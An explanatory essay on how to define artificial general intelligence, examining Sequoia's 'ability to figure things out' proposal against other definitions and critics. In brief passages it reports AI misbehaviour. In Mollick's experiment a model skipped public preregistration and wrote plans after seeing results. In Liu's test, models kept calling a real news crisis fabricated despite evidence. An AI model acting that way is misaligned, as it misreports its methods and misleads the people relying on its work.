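# Defining artificial general intelligence by the ability to figure things out

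## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at a wide range of tasks, usually as compared with a human. People who use the term agree on roughly that much, but they disagree on how wide the range has to be, how good the system has to be within it, and which humans set the standard. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a common definition: a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In January 2026, two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said that it had arrived.

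The choice of definition matters in practice. Several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the partnership between Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI made declaring AGI a contractual matter and required independent experts to verify any declaration.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud was worried about what would happen to the balance of power once factories and armies could run themselves. He describes AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and works in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Despite the comparison with the brain, this definition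 is mostly about what the system gets done. Gubrud adds that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is whether they "can be used to replace human brains in tasks" such as running a mine or piloting an airplane.

Hardly anyone picked the phrase up from there. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he found this too provocative, because narrow AI (a system for one kind of task) is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Its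 opposite is "weak AI", which is a rude name for a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about the new name, because no real-world intelligence is totally general and nobody has a very clear idea what "intelligence" means.

The meaning has drifted since. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes the range of tasks narrowing steadily, from anything a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to anything a human could do at a computer, to only most of the economically valuable part of that. The narrowing was less steady than that. Legg and Goertzel's version in the 2000s already left out physical work, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still had cooking in a stranger's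 kitchen on a list of AGI tests in 2022. The expected level of ability has also risen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the journalist George Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions.

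### Generality and level of performance

The range of tasks and the expected level are separate dimensions, so the first could shrink while the second rose. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call them generality and performance in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "levels of AGI". Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

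Musser uses two examples to distinguish how general a machine is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. An early large language model, a program that learned to predict the next word of a text and could then respond to written requests, wrote poorly and was often wrong, but it could attempt a letter, a translation or a short piece of code. Nobody considers the calculator an AGI, and Morris and colleagues classify it as "No AI". Fletcher and Khan similarly observe that search engines and spreadsheets have long beaten any individual at recall and calculation without anyone calling them AGI.

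Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that generality is more or less enough by itself for AGI, and that the chatbots of that year had it. Engineers build a narrow system by picking a task, collecting data for it and training the system to do it. The new language models, by contrast, performed competently on tasks that nobody had trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five respects in which the models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the media they handled (text, images, sometimes sound), the languages they used, and their "instructability". The argument depends mostly on instructability, because a model that can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the request has a range that extends beyond its training data to anything a user can describe. They conceded that the models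 invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But ENIAC, the computer of 1945, was slow and unreliable too, and historians still recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected the claim within about a week. Morris and colleagues replied in a more measured way that generality is crucial but has to come with performance, and that a model that does mathematics without being reliably right does not perform well enough. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", roughly equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. They placed no system at the next level, "Competent AGI", which requires matching at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

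It is hard to say how far apart the two sides were. Under the definition that Morris and colleagues use, one has to decide how well a system must do a task for it to count before measuring the system's breadth. A 2023 chatbot could handle nearly any task that can be put into words if a relevant and mostly sensible answer was enough, but not much more than short essays and simple code if the answer had to be as good as a skilled adult's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did write "competently", which is a claim about the level of performance, but they seem to have meant a low level.

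### Meaning, measurement and threshold

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived tend to mix up three questions: what the term means, how to test for it, and what result is enough. Fever is a simpler example. It means an abnormally high body temperature. A thermometer measures it, with somewhat different results in the ear and under the tongue. Whether 37.8 °C counts as a fever is a convention, which doctors could change without learning anything new about the patient. For AGI, all three questions are unsettled. The heads of two technology companies declared in September 2026 that it had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

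The companies' own definitions already differ on what AGI means. Of the three that Fletcher and Khan compare, Microsoft's refers to matching human performance at all tasks, Google's to most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's to most economically valuable work. None of the three specifies which humans the system is measured against. It could be the best human at each task, someone picked at random, or an average over humanity. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the conditions of access and effort are also left unstated, though it presumably matters whether the human may look things up, and for how long. Morris and colleagues are unusually explicit about the comparison group. They compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who do not know English.

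Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still need a way to test for it. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions that the exam left out. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn that we can't infer the same about a model whose developers tuned it to that type of exam. Marcus proposes five tasks as tests, including understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them all might not show that it is one.

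A test can create the appearance of a threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take an example from the researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. On a test of sums with five-digit numbers, small language models get everything wrong, but above a certain size, models suddenly get most of the sums right. If the test also includes shorter sums and gives partial credit for correct digits, the same models' scores rise gradually with size. Partly for this reason, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes or no, though they also say that AGI already exists.

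Keeping the questions apart helps in reading forecasts. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away, weeks after OpenAI's president had said it was here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about timelines to differences in definition, and this looks like an example. Earlier that year, Hassabis had named continual learning, memory and more dependable reasoning among the missing pieces. Someone could agree that AI lacks all of these and still say that AGI is here, if their definition does not require them.

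### Kinds of definition, and what they apply to

A functional definition is based on what a system gets done, regardless of how it works inside. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A technical definition precisely states a property of the system. For example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formula, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) reproduces, scores an agent by adding up how well it does in every possible environment, with a weight for each. A benchmark-based definition uses a score on a specified set of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten domains of human cognitive ability and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 57 percent.

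The borders between kinds of definition are not sharp. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which sounds functional, and only their formula makes it technical. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a technical definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and builds a benchmark to go with it, but does not claim to have found the "one true" definition. Aguilera Briones instead sorts definitions by what each counts as the achievement. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on breadth of tasks, transfer from one task to another, a list of capabilities, and a single underlying mechanism, and finds each kind incomplete on its own.

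A definition also has to specify what it applies to, which is easy to leave vague with current AI. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a learned function that takes in text or images and produces an output. A harness is the software around the model. It determines what the model sees, which tools the model can call, where notes and intermediate results go, and when the work stops. From here on, "agent" means an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and adjusts to the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent".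 OpenAI's wording stresses getting tasks done independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

The harness can greatly change a test result. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a test in unfamiliar interactive environments with the testers' standard harness, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone who uses this test to argue that Astra is or isn't an AGI should say which combination of model and harness they mean.

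### One system, two verdicts

Imagine that everyone agrees on the following facts about an agent that a company hires out for all kinds of work. It needs no supervision, and it does most of the paid jobs in the economy better than the people who now hold them. Its model learns nothing after training, but the harness keeps notes in files that the model rereads at the start of each job. The agent needs forty rounds of a new board game to play as well as an ordinary adult does after three.

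Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, this agent is an AGI because it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably have called it one long before it got this good. It would not qualify on a battery of tests like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes long-term memory, unless the examiners counted the harness's files as the memory the model lacks. By Chollet's standard, the forty rounds count heavily against it, however much work it does. Observing the agent further would not resolve these disagreements, because they don't result from missing facts.

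Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a scale of capability levels, psychological testing or skill acquisition. The economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Aguilera Briones concludes more broadly that evidence about capabilities cannot be relied on to end the dispute.

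That is probably right for now, but it depends on what the systems are like. If the imagined agent had a lasting memory and learned the board game in three rounds, nearly every definition above would count it as AGI. The definitions differ on systems that are very strong in some abilities but weak in others that people find easy, and Hendrycks and colleagues found this uneven profile in the models they tested.

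## The proposal to define AGI as the ability to figure things out

Pat Grady, who runs Sequoia Capital with Alfred Lin, and Sonya Huang, a partner there, published their definition in a short Sequoia essay, *2026: This is AGI*. At the start of the essay, they recall asking some leading AI researchers, years earlier, how they defined AGI. The researchers replied that they each had their own definition but would know AGI when they saw it. Grady and Huang define AGI as the ability to figure things out.

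Grady and Huang call this a functional definition because, as investors, they don't think they have the "moral authority" to propose a technical one. They admit in a footnote that such an imprecise definition will not settle any philosophical debates. But they argue that a person trying to get something done wants an AI that can just figure it out, and cares more about whether it does than how. Under this definition, they consider long-horizon agents, which keep working on one task through many steps, to be "functionally AGI", with coding agents as the first example.

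They wrote the essay mainly for founders. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026) summarizes an interview from the same week, in which both worried about founders who expected AGI to solve the big problems by itself and saw no point in building anything now. Huang argued that existing capabilities would be enormously valuable even if all research stopped, and said that she and Grady were not predicting superintelligence or AI that rapidly improves itself. Beliūnas (2026), in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*, reports that Grady made the claim again in September 2026, telling Boston College's investment committee that AGI had arrived in November 2025.

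### Knowledge, reasoning and iteration

Grady and Huang divide the ability into three ingredients, for both people and AI: background knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to iterate, which means trying something, looking at the result and trying again. An AI gets its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the text in a very large collection. It reasons by using extra computation when it answers, typically to write out intermediate steps, and it iterates when it runs as an agent. Grady and Huang date the arrival of knowledge to ChatGPT in 2022, reasoning to OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and iteration to Claude Code and other coding agents in the last weeks before the essay.

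Engineers can keep an agent on track for longer by training the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or by improving the harness. For example, a better harness might pass notes between stages of the work and condense a long history to fit the model's input. The ability to figure things out therefore belongs to the model and harness together.

The ingredients are probably best read as explaining why agents can now figure things out, not as part of the definition. If they were part of it, a system that got the same results another way would not count, yet Grady and Huang say that the way hardly matters. Huang's list also changed within months. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* gives the three ingredients presented at Sequoia's April conference as models, tools and harnesses, which are more like the components of a product. cnyes' *AGI時代正式降臨 紅杉資本定義「AI代理經濟」*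 reports a somewhat firmer definition from the same event, in which an agent is commercially equivalent to AGI if it can be assigned a task, recovers from failures and persists until it finishes.

### The recruiting example

Grady and Huang explain what they mean with a story about hiring. A founder asks an agent to find a developer relations lead, someone who represents a company to the programmers who use its products. The person should be technical enough to earn senior engineers' respect, and should enjoy being on Twitter. The founder doesn't say how to look.

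The agent first guesses that job titles will identify good candidates. It searches LinkedIn for people with the right titles at competing companies and gets hundreds of profiles, but titles do not show who is good at the job. The agent then tries a second hypothesis, that good candidates give talks people want to watch. It searches YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers, and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. Then it looks them up on Twitter. Half of them have inactive accounts or only repost their employer's articles, and about a dozen have a real following.

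So far the agent has looked for people who would be good at the job, but it also needs someone who might take it. It guesses that people who have posted less in the last three months may be losing interest in their current job, so it narrows the list to them, which leaves three names. One has just announced a new role, and another is a founder who has just raised money. The third works at a company that recently laid off marketing staff, and her last talk was about the startup's area. The agent drafts an email to her suggesting a casual conversation. The whole search takes 31 minutes.

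The switch from job titles to talks is a good example of figuring something out, because nobody told the agent to do it. The later steps are less impressive. People post less for many reasons, and the agent never checks whether the woman wants to leave. The founder also asked for someone who enjoys being on Twitter, so a drop in posting is an odd thing to select for. Grady and Huang say that results are what count, but their main example ends before anyone sends the email, with no reply, interview or hire. They don't name the founder or the product either, so the example reads more like an illustration than a record of something that happened.

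Grady and Huang admit that agents still make things up, lose track of context and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". They think these failures are increasingly fixable.

### The argument, premise by premise

The essay is informal, but one can reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. What matters about an AI system is the result, not how the system gets it.
2. What we value in a generally intelligent person is the ability to figure things out.
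3. Long-horizon agents can now figure things out.
4. So long-horizon agents are functionally AGI.

The focus on results makes sense for someone buying work. But buyers also want to know how well a system will do next time, and how it got its last result is evidence about that. The recruiting agent will probably find another good candidate if it found the last one through a sound chain of checks, but it may not if it made a lucky guess about posting habits. So even a buyer with no interest in the nature of intelligence has a reason to ask how the system works.

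We value people who can figure things out, but we also value them for remembering what they learned last month, asking for help at the right moment and noticing when their own work is bad. Grady and Huang could fairly reply that these abilities are part of figuring things out, but that would make it harder to show that agents can figure things out.

In January 2026 they had little evidence that agents could figure things out. They offered the recruiting story and a list of products that, in their words, function as a legal associate, a recruiter or a mathematician. They also wrote that agents, like generally intelligent people, can work on their own for hours, but said that agents work reliably for about 30 minutes.

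Later evidence is much better. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of open-ended goals. One was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which Mollick knew of no public instructions. The model studied the source code of the keyboard's two control apps, learned how a program could change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and then produced six playable games on the first try. Another goal was to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. The model chose the question, found the data, and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 percent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1.

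It's hard to deny that this is figuring things out. Yet Mollick calls the model only "almost" AGI, because he uses a stricter definition that requires it to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model was also supposed to preregister the study by publicly committing to a hypothesis and methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. When Mollick had it rebuild a famous literature course as a website, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such problems within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it did not identify them by itself.

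The bigger weakness of the argument is that its conclusion follows only if "figure things out" means the same thing in the premise about people and the premise about agents, and the meaning can change between them. When we say that a person can figure things out, we usually mean that they can deal with more or less whatever comes up. The evidence about agents concerns particular tasks, with a particular amount of help and a particular failure rate.

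### Six parameters the phrase leaves open

A test of whether a system can figure things out has to specify at least six things: which problems the system must solve, how new they are to it, how much help it gets, how reliably it must succeed, at what cost, and compared with whom.

All of Grady and Huang's examples are problems one can solve at a computer. In the TBPN Digest interview, Huang conceded that there is a gap between digital and physical work but expected robotics to narrow it. Mollick excludes physical work and interacting with other people from the start, and notes that this leaves out most jobs.

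Novelty is harder to judge. The recruiting task involves a new company and new candidates, but finding candidates online is a familiar kind of problem, and the model's training data presumably includes a lot of advice about it. The USB keyboard is a better test of novelty, although writing small games is familiar too.

The amount of help can vary a lot for the same goal. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time per month. The model screened 22 ideas and planned a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects cities are about to fund. Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch but suspected that the business would have had a real chance with a few hours of human work a week. So whether the model can figure out how to run a business may depend on how much time its human helper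 has.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. A surgeon or an accountant would want a rate far higher than 80 percent.

Cost includes the price of computation, the damage from mistakes and the time people spend on checking. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. It did keep the shop open, which is a sort of success if the losses are ignored. Mollick's research paper took less than an hour of his time, but no human has fully checked its 182 pages, and doing so could easily take longer.

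Grady and Huang compare agents with "generally intelligent people" in one place and with a great recruiter in another. Another investor, Marc Andreessen, uses a different standard. In TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, he says that AGI is here because 99 percent of the time AI gives him better answers than almost any expert he has access to. Those experts are a high bar, but answering a question is a much smaller task than filling a vacancy, as a recruiter does.

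### A chess engine, a search engine, a coding agent and a company

A chess engine can figure out the best move in a position nobody has seen before. It does this cheaply, almost without fail, without help, and better than any human. It therefore does extremely well on five of the six parameters, and only the narrow range of problems it can solve rules it out. Grady and Huang surely don't want to count it as AGI, but "the ability to figure things out" excludes it only if "things" means many different kinds of things, which they leave the reader to assume.

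A search engine covers a wide range of topics, but it needs too much help to count as AGI under this definition. The user does most of the figuring out by choosing the search terms, judging the results, and deciding what to search for next.

Grady and Huang's clearest example is a coding agent. Given a bug, it guesses at the cause, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. If its guess was wrong, it learns this quickly from a failed test. The recruiting agent followed the same loop, but it had no such check on its guess about posting habits. In the comments under *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected the agents of the time to do badly at "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops", and another thought they were much less competent outside coding. A coding agent is therefore an AGI if figuring things out in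 software is enough, but perhaps not if the same agent must also run a shop.

A company can figure out things that none of its employees could alone, such as how to design, make and sell a new computer chip. It isn't artificial in the relevant sense, but if only results matter, it has more of the ability than any single person, so it is a useful comparison for large teams of agents. R&D World reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had been achieved, having in mind an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. So by his account, the agents meet the standard of one successful app developer but not that of a large company.

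### Other functional definitions

A functional definition can be more precise than this. Almost a year earlier, Miessler (2025) drew the same distinction in *Functional vs. Technical AGI*. Miessler defines functional AGI as a system that can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, and technical AGI as, roughly, a system that can generalize what it knows to challenges it has never seen. Like Grady and Huang, Miessler does not feel qualified to define the technical kind precisely.

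Miessler specifies several of the parameters. The benchmark is an average or "decent" office worker in a specific year, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to work with AI. The problems are those the worker faces on the job: going through onboarding, joining video calls, writing code and reports, taking feedback, and changing direction when a project changes. An agent that works reliably for half an hour, as Grady and Huang described the agents of January 2026, could hardly hold down that job. Grady and Huang's standard is therefore considerably lower than Miessler's, although both are functional.

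Miessler also gives a better argument for ignoring how the system works inside. Even if it is really 319 separate models that an elaborate program coordinates to look like one general mind, people still lose jobs or fail to get them, and about a billion people do knowledge work. This seems right if the question is how AI will affect employment. The system's inner workings may still matter for other questions, and Miessler doesn't say otherwise.

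Taylor's *Stop Making Sense* quotes a third version from Peter Flint, in which functional AGI arrives when people stop auditing the intelligence and start relying on it. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* includes a similar-sounding remark by Augmented Mind and Manolo Remiddi, that AGI is the point where one can trust the output without checking. But people can rely on a system that doesn't deserve it, so carelessness alone could satisfy Flint's condition, though not Remiddi's.

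### The critics and the commercial interest

Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, called the Sequoia essay both useful and dangerous. Liu, who builds AI products, sent it to co-founders because its contrast between AI that talks and AI that does things pushed them to be more ambitious. But Liu objects that the AGI label obscures what agents can do and doesn't help people judge when to trust them.

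In Liu's best example, from that same month, Liu gave several AI tools, including ChatGPT 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, a screenshot of the Wikipedia page on the political crisis over Greenland and asked them to analyze the crisis. Every model replied that the crisis was made up. When Liu cited real news reports, ChatGPT still answered that there was no crisis. This is the right kind of counterexample because the models, unlike the recruiting agent, did not change course when the evidence went against them. But it was one person's test of chat tools on one topic, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

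Liu's other two objections are weaker. One is that models reflect the ideology of the companies that make them, so they don't approach problems with a blank slate. People don't either, and they still figure things out. The other is that the same request can produce different answers even when the facts are fixed, which is a complaint about reliability. Liu prefers the name "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", but that doesn't fit well either, since one model can work on contracts, sales and software.

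Liu also notes that Sequoia is a major investor in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) dates Sequoia's first investment in OpenAI to 2021 and reported in February 2026 that the firm was likely to invest in Anthropic too. The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise* reports that Sequoia also has a stake in Elon Musk's xAI, and that its previous head had avoided Anthropic before Grady and Lin took over.

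The essay also names eight startups whose agents supposedly function as professionals, and Sequoia has invested in at least seven of them. Sequoia Capital's *Daniel Nadler* and *Partnering with Juicebox* show its investments in OpenEvidence and the recruiting company Juicebox. Mascarenhas reported that Sequoia led a deal for Harvey, which makes legal software. Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Sequoia* lists Day AI and Harmonic. VCBacked's *Sequoia Capital Portfolio Companies* lists Ricursive, and the same directory lists XBOW. Grady and Huang say they are investors but don't mention any of these stakes. Juicebox's software searches thousands of profiles, scores the candidates and writes to the best ones, which is roughly what the agent in their story does.

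This doesn't show that they are wrong, but it is a reason not to take their word that a product "functions as a recruiter", and the essay contains little other evidence. Their financial interest also doesn't fully explain their position. In 2024, when Sequoia already owned part of OpenAI, Grady and Huang published Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, in which they doubted that larger language models would be enough. They cited Chollet's definition of AGI as the efficiency of acquiring new skills, and wrote that AGI had to be flexible enough to learn new things and certain enough to be reliable about what it had learned.

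Reasoning models and capable agents appeared after that article, so it was reasonable to reconsider. But the definition changed along with the technology. In 2026, Grady and Huang don't return to the question of how efficiently agents learn new skills, and they treat unreliability, which in 2024 kept language models from being AGI, as a defect that an AGI may have. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, had earlier accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "premature declaration of victory, through redefinition". That accusation partly applies to Grady and Huang too, though they are open about using their own definition.

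### Whether a loose definition can guide decisions

One can accept most of these criticisms and still find the definition useful. *AGI is Here* argues for "minimum viable AGI", a system just general enough that it is reasonable to start using the word, even though many people would still disagree. A reader of the post supports this with an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends are hiking up a mountain into a cloud. Nobody can say exactly when they entered it, but at some point they should rope themselves together so that nobody gets lost. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar argument about schools in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. Bauschard doesn't think that GPT-6 Astra proves AGI has arrived, but argues that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition.

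This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a concept needs sharp borders, but a weaker defense of the word "AGI". The hikers need the rope because they can't see each other, whether or not they call the mist a cloud. Another reader of *AGI is Here* objected that calling a useful system "AGI" adds no information. A third thought it would be more persuasive to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, and worried that people would be underwhelmed by current systems and stop listening to later warnings.

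The definition probably works best as a prompt to examine what agents can do. Grady and Huang use it this way towards the end of their essay, where they ask founders which tasks in their field require persistence, whether their agents can do that work reliably, and how they would price it. Those questions cover three of the six parameters, and a founder with good answers can decide what to build without settling whether the agent is an AGI.

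## Finding out how versus already knowing how

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described general intelligence as the ability to figure things out in a 2022 work, before Grady and Huang used the phrase, and he was clearer about what it excludes. A system can succeed at a task because it already knows how to do it or because it can find out how. Byrnes means only the ability to find out. This makes the idea more exact, since even a very long list of successes doesn't show whether the system had to find anything out.

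### Folding proteins and inventing AlphaFold

The main example in Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* (2022) is protein folding. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this extremely well and does nothing else. If someone asked an AI as general as a very competent human to predict a protein's shape, and it had no idea how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read papers and textbooks and set about inventing it.

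AlphaFold would easily win a test that covered only proteins, because a general system might need years to catch up. The general system would have an advantage only if the test covered something else, such as directing traffic.

Byrnes later summed up the idea in a slogan that defines AGI as "being able to figure it out" when one doesn't know how to do something, rather than as already being able to do many things. A reader quotes the slogan in the comments under *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 LessWrong post.

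*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) applied this to how people would put AGI to work. There are 8 billion copies of basically one human brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects the same of AGI. He imagines an AI that spends a day reading about cryptocurrency and playing with the code, and ends up understanding it better than the world's experts. Finding out, in his sense, therefore includes learning something the system can go on using.

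In the same essay, Byrnes predicts that the most powerful AI will work more like a brain than like a language model. The definition doesn't depend on that prediction, so a language model that could find things out in this way would also qualify.

Byrnes does not claim that there is a sharp line between AI that knows and AI that finds out. A commenter on *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ that Byrnes published in March 2024, argued that the contrast is only one of degree, because language models would gradually turn into what Byrnes describes if they had longer memory, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning. Byrnes replied that he had written the FAQ for people who imagine future AI as a ChatGPT that makes fewer mistakes. That doesn't really answer the objection, but a difference of degree can still be a useful distinction, since memory and reasoning are different abilities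 in people too, although everyone has some of each.

### The no-free-lunch objection

Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, argued in a podcast interview that AGI in the literal sense is impossible. He relied on the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s. Roughly, no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all possible tasks, so an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do badly on others.

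For example, a lamp is either on or off on each of ten days, and a learner sees the first nine days and has to predict the tenth. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible histories, which form 512 pairs that match for nine days and differ on the tenth. The learner sees the same nine days for both histories in a pair, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all 1,024 histories, it is right exactly half the time, whether it expects the lamp to carry on as before or to do the reverse.

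The result depends on giving every history equal weight, including the many in which the lamp goes on and off without any pattern. In a real house, people switch lamps by habit, and a learner that looks for patterns will be right much more than half the time. Richards acknowledged this, saying that the set of all possible tasks includes "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs AI to do, and that no proof rules out a system that is good at everything we might want.

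His remaining argument was therefore an intuition. He thought a system could be as general as a human, perhaps somewhat more so, but he didn't think any single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat with you about your grandmother's visit.

Byrnes replies by changing the items on the list so that the system has to build other systems for folding proteins, managing traffic and so on, rather than do these tasks itself. He asks whether the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young adult with 30 years, a computing cluster and all the relevant scientific literature, could build a first-rate program for folding proteins. He also asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard if he had a robotics lab and money for technicians, or a factory for new materials if he had enough money to buy land and hire people. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time.

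Byrnes calls jobs like folding proteins and directing traffic downstream tasks, and these two have almost nothing in common. The upstream task is to figure out what kind of system would do the job and then build it, which he thinks is much the same from one job to the next. He suggests asking any successful startup founder for a list of everything they had to figure out.

The reply doesn't get around the theorem, because choosing a method is also a task, and no way of choosing methods beats all the others over all possible problems. But it doesn't need to, since Richards had already conceded that the theorem doesn't settle the matter for the problems people care about. Byrnes also uses "general" in a sense that allows for exceptions, as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than in the sense of a general proof.

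Byrnes does need the upstream tasks to share a skill, which is an empirical claim. His best evidence is that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same kind of brain, which can't have evolved for computers or rockets. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* offers a candidate for the shared skill. People can model anything they can describe mathematically, and they make complicated things manageable by grouping the parts, such as by treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The hard part is finding a grouping that helps. The ability to model anything in principle isn't enough, because an ordinary computer with enough memory has it too.

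The evidence about individuals is weaker. Successful founders are a selected group, and many of them would presumably make poor mathematicians. Von Neumann was also one of the most versatile scientists of his century, and in two of the three cases he hires people who already know things. Byrnes is willing to count hired help. He says that if an AGI couldn't write good advertising copy, it could train another AI that was as good at it as the advertising executive David Ogilvy. Richards had already raised this possibility and wondered how far such a collection would count as an AGI, whereas Byrnes would call it one without hesitation.

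I think of the difference this way: a manager who hires a translator has not learned Portuguese, but the letter still gets translated.

### What counts as new to a system that has read almost everything

It's easy to tell finding out from knowing in the protein example, because Byrnes stipulates that the AI doesn't know how to fold proteins. It's much harder with a real language model, because developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written, including the papers and textbooks that the imagined AI would have to read. When such a model solves a problem, it may have worked out a method or remembered one.

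A task can reasonably be called new to a system to the extent that neither the answer nor a method for finding it was in the training data, the harness or the request. By this standard, turning Mollick's USB keyboard into a games console was more novel than filling the founder's vacancy.

The standard can also be too high. If using any familiar method disqualifies a solution, then people hardly ever find out how to do anything either. The engineers who led the work on the moon rocket had been building rockets for decades. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after years of watching traffic and steering bicycles.

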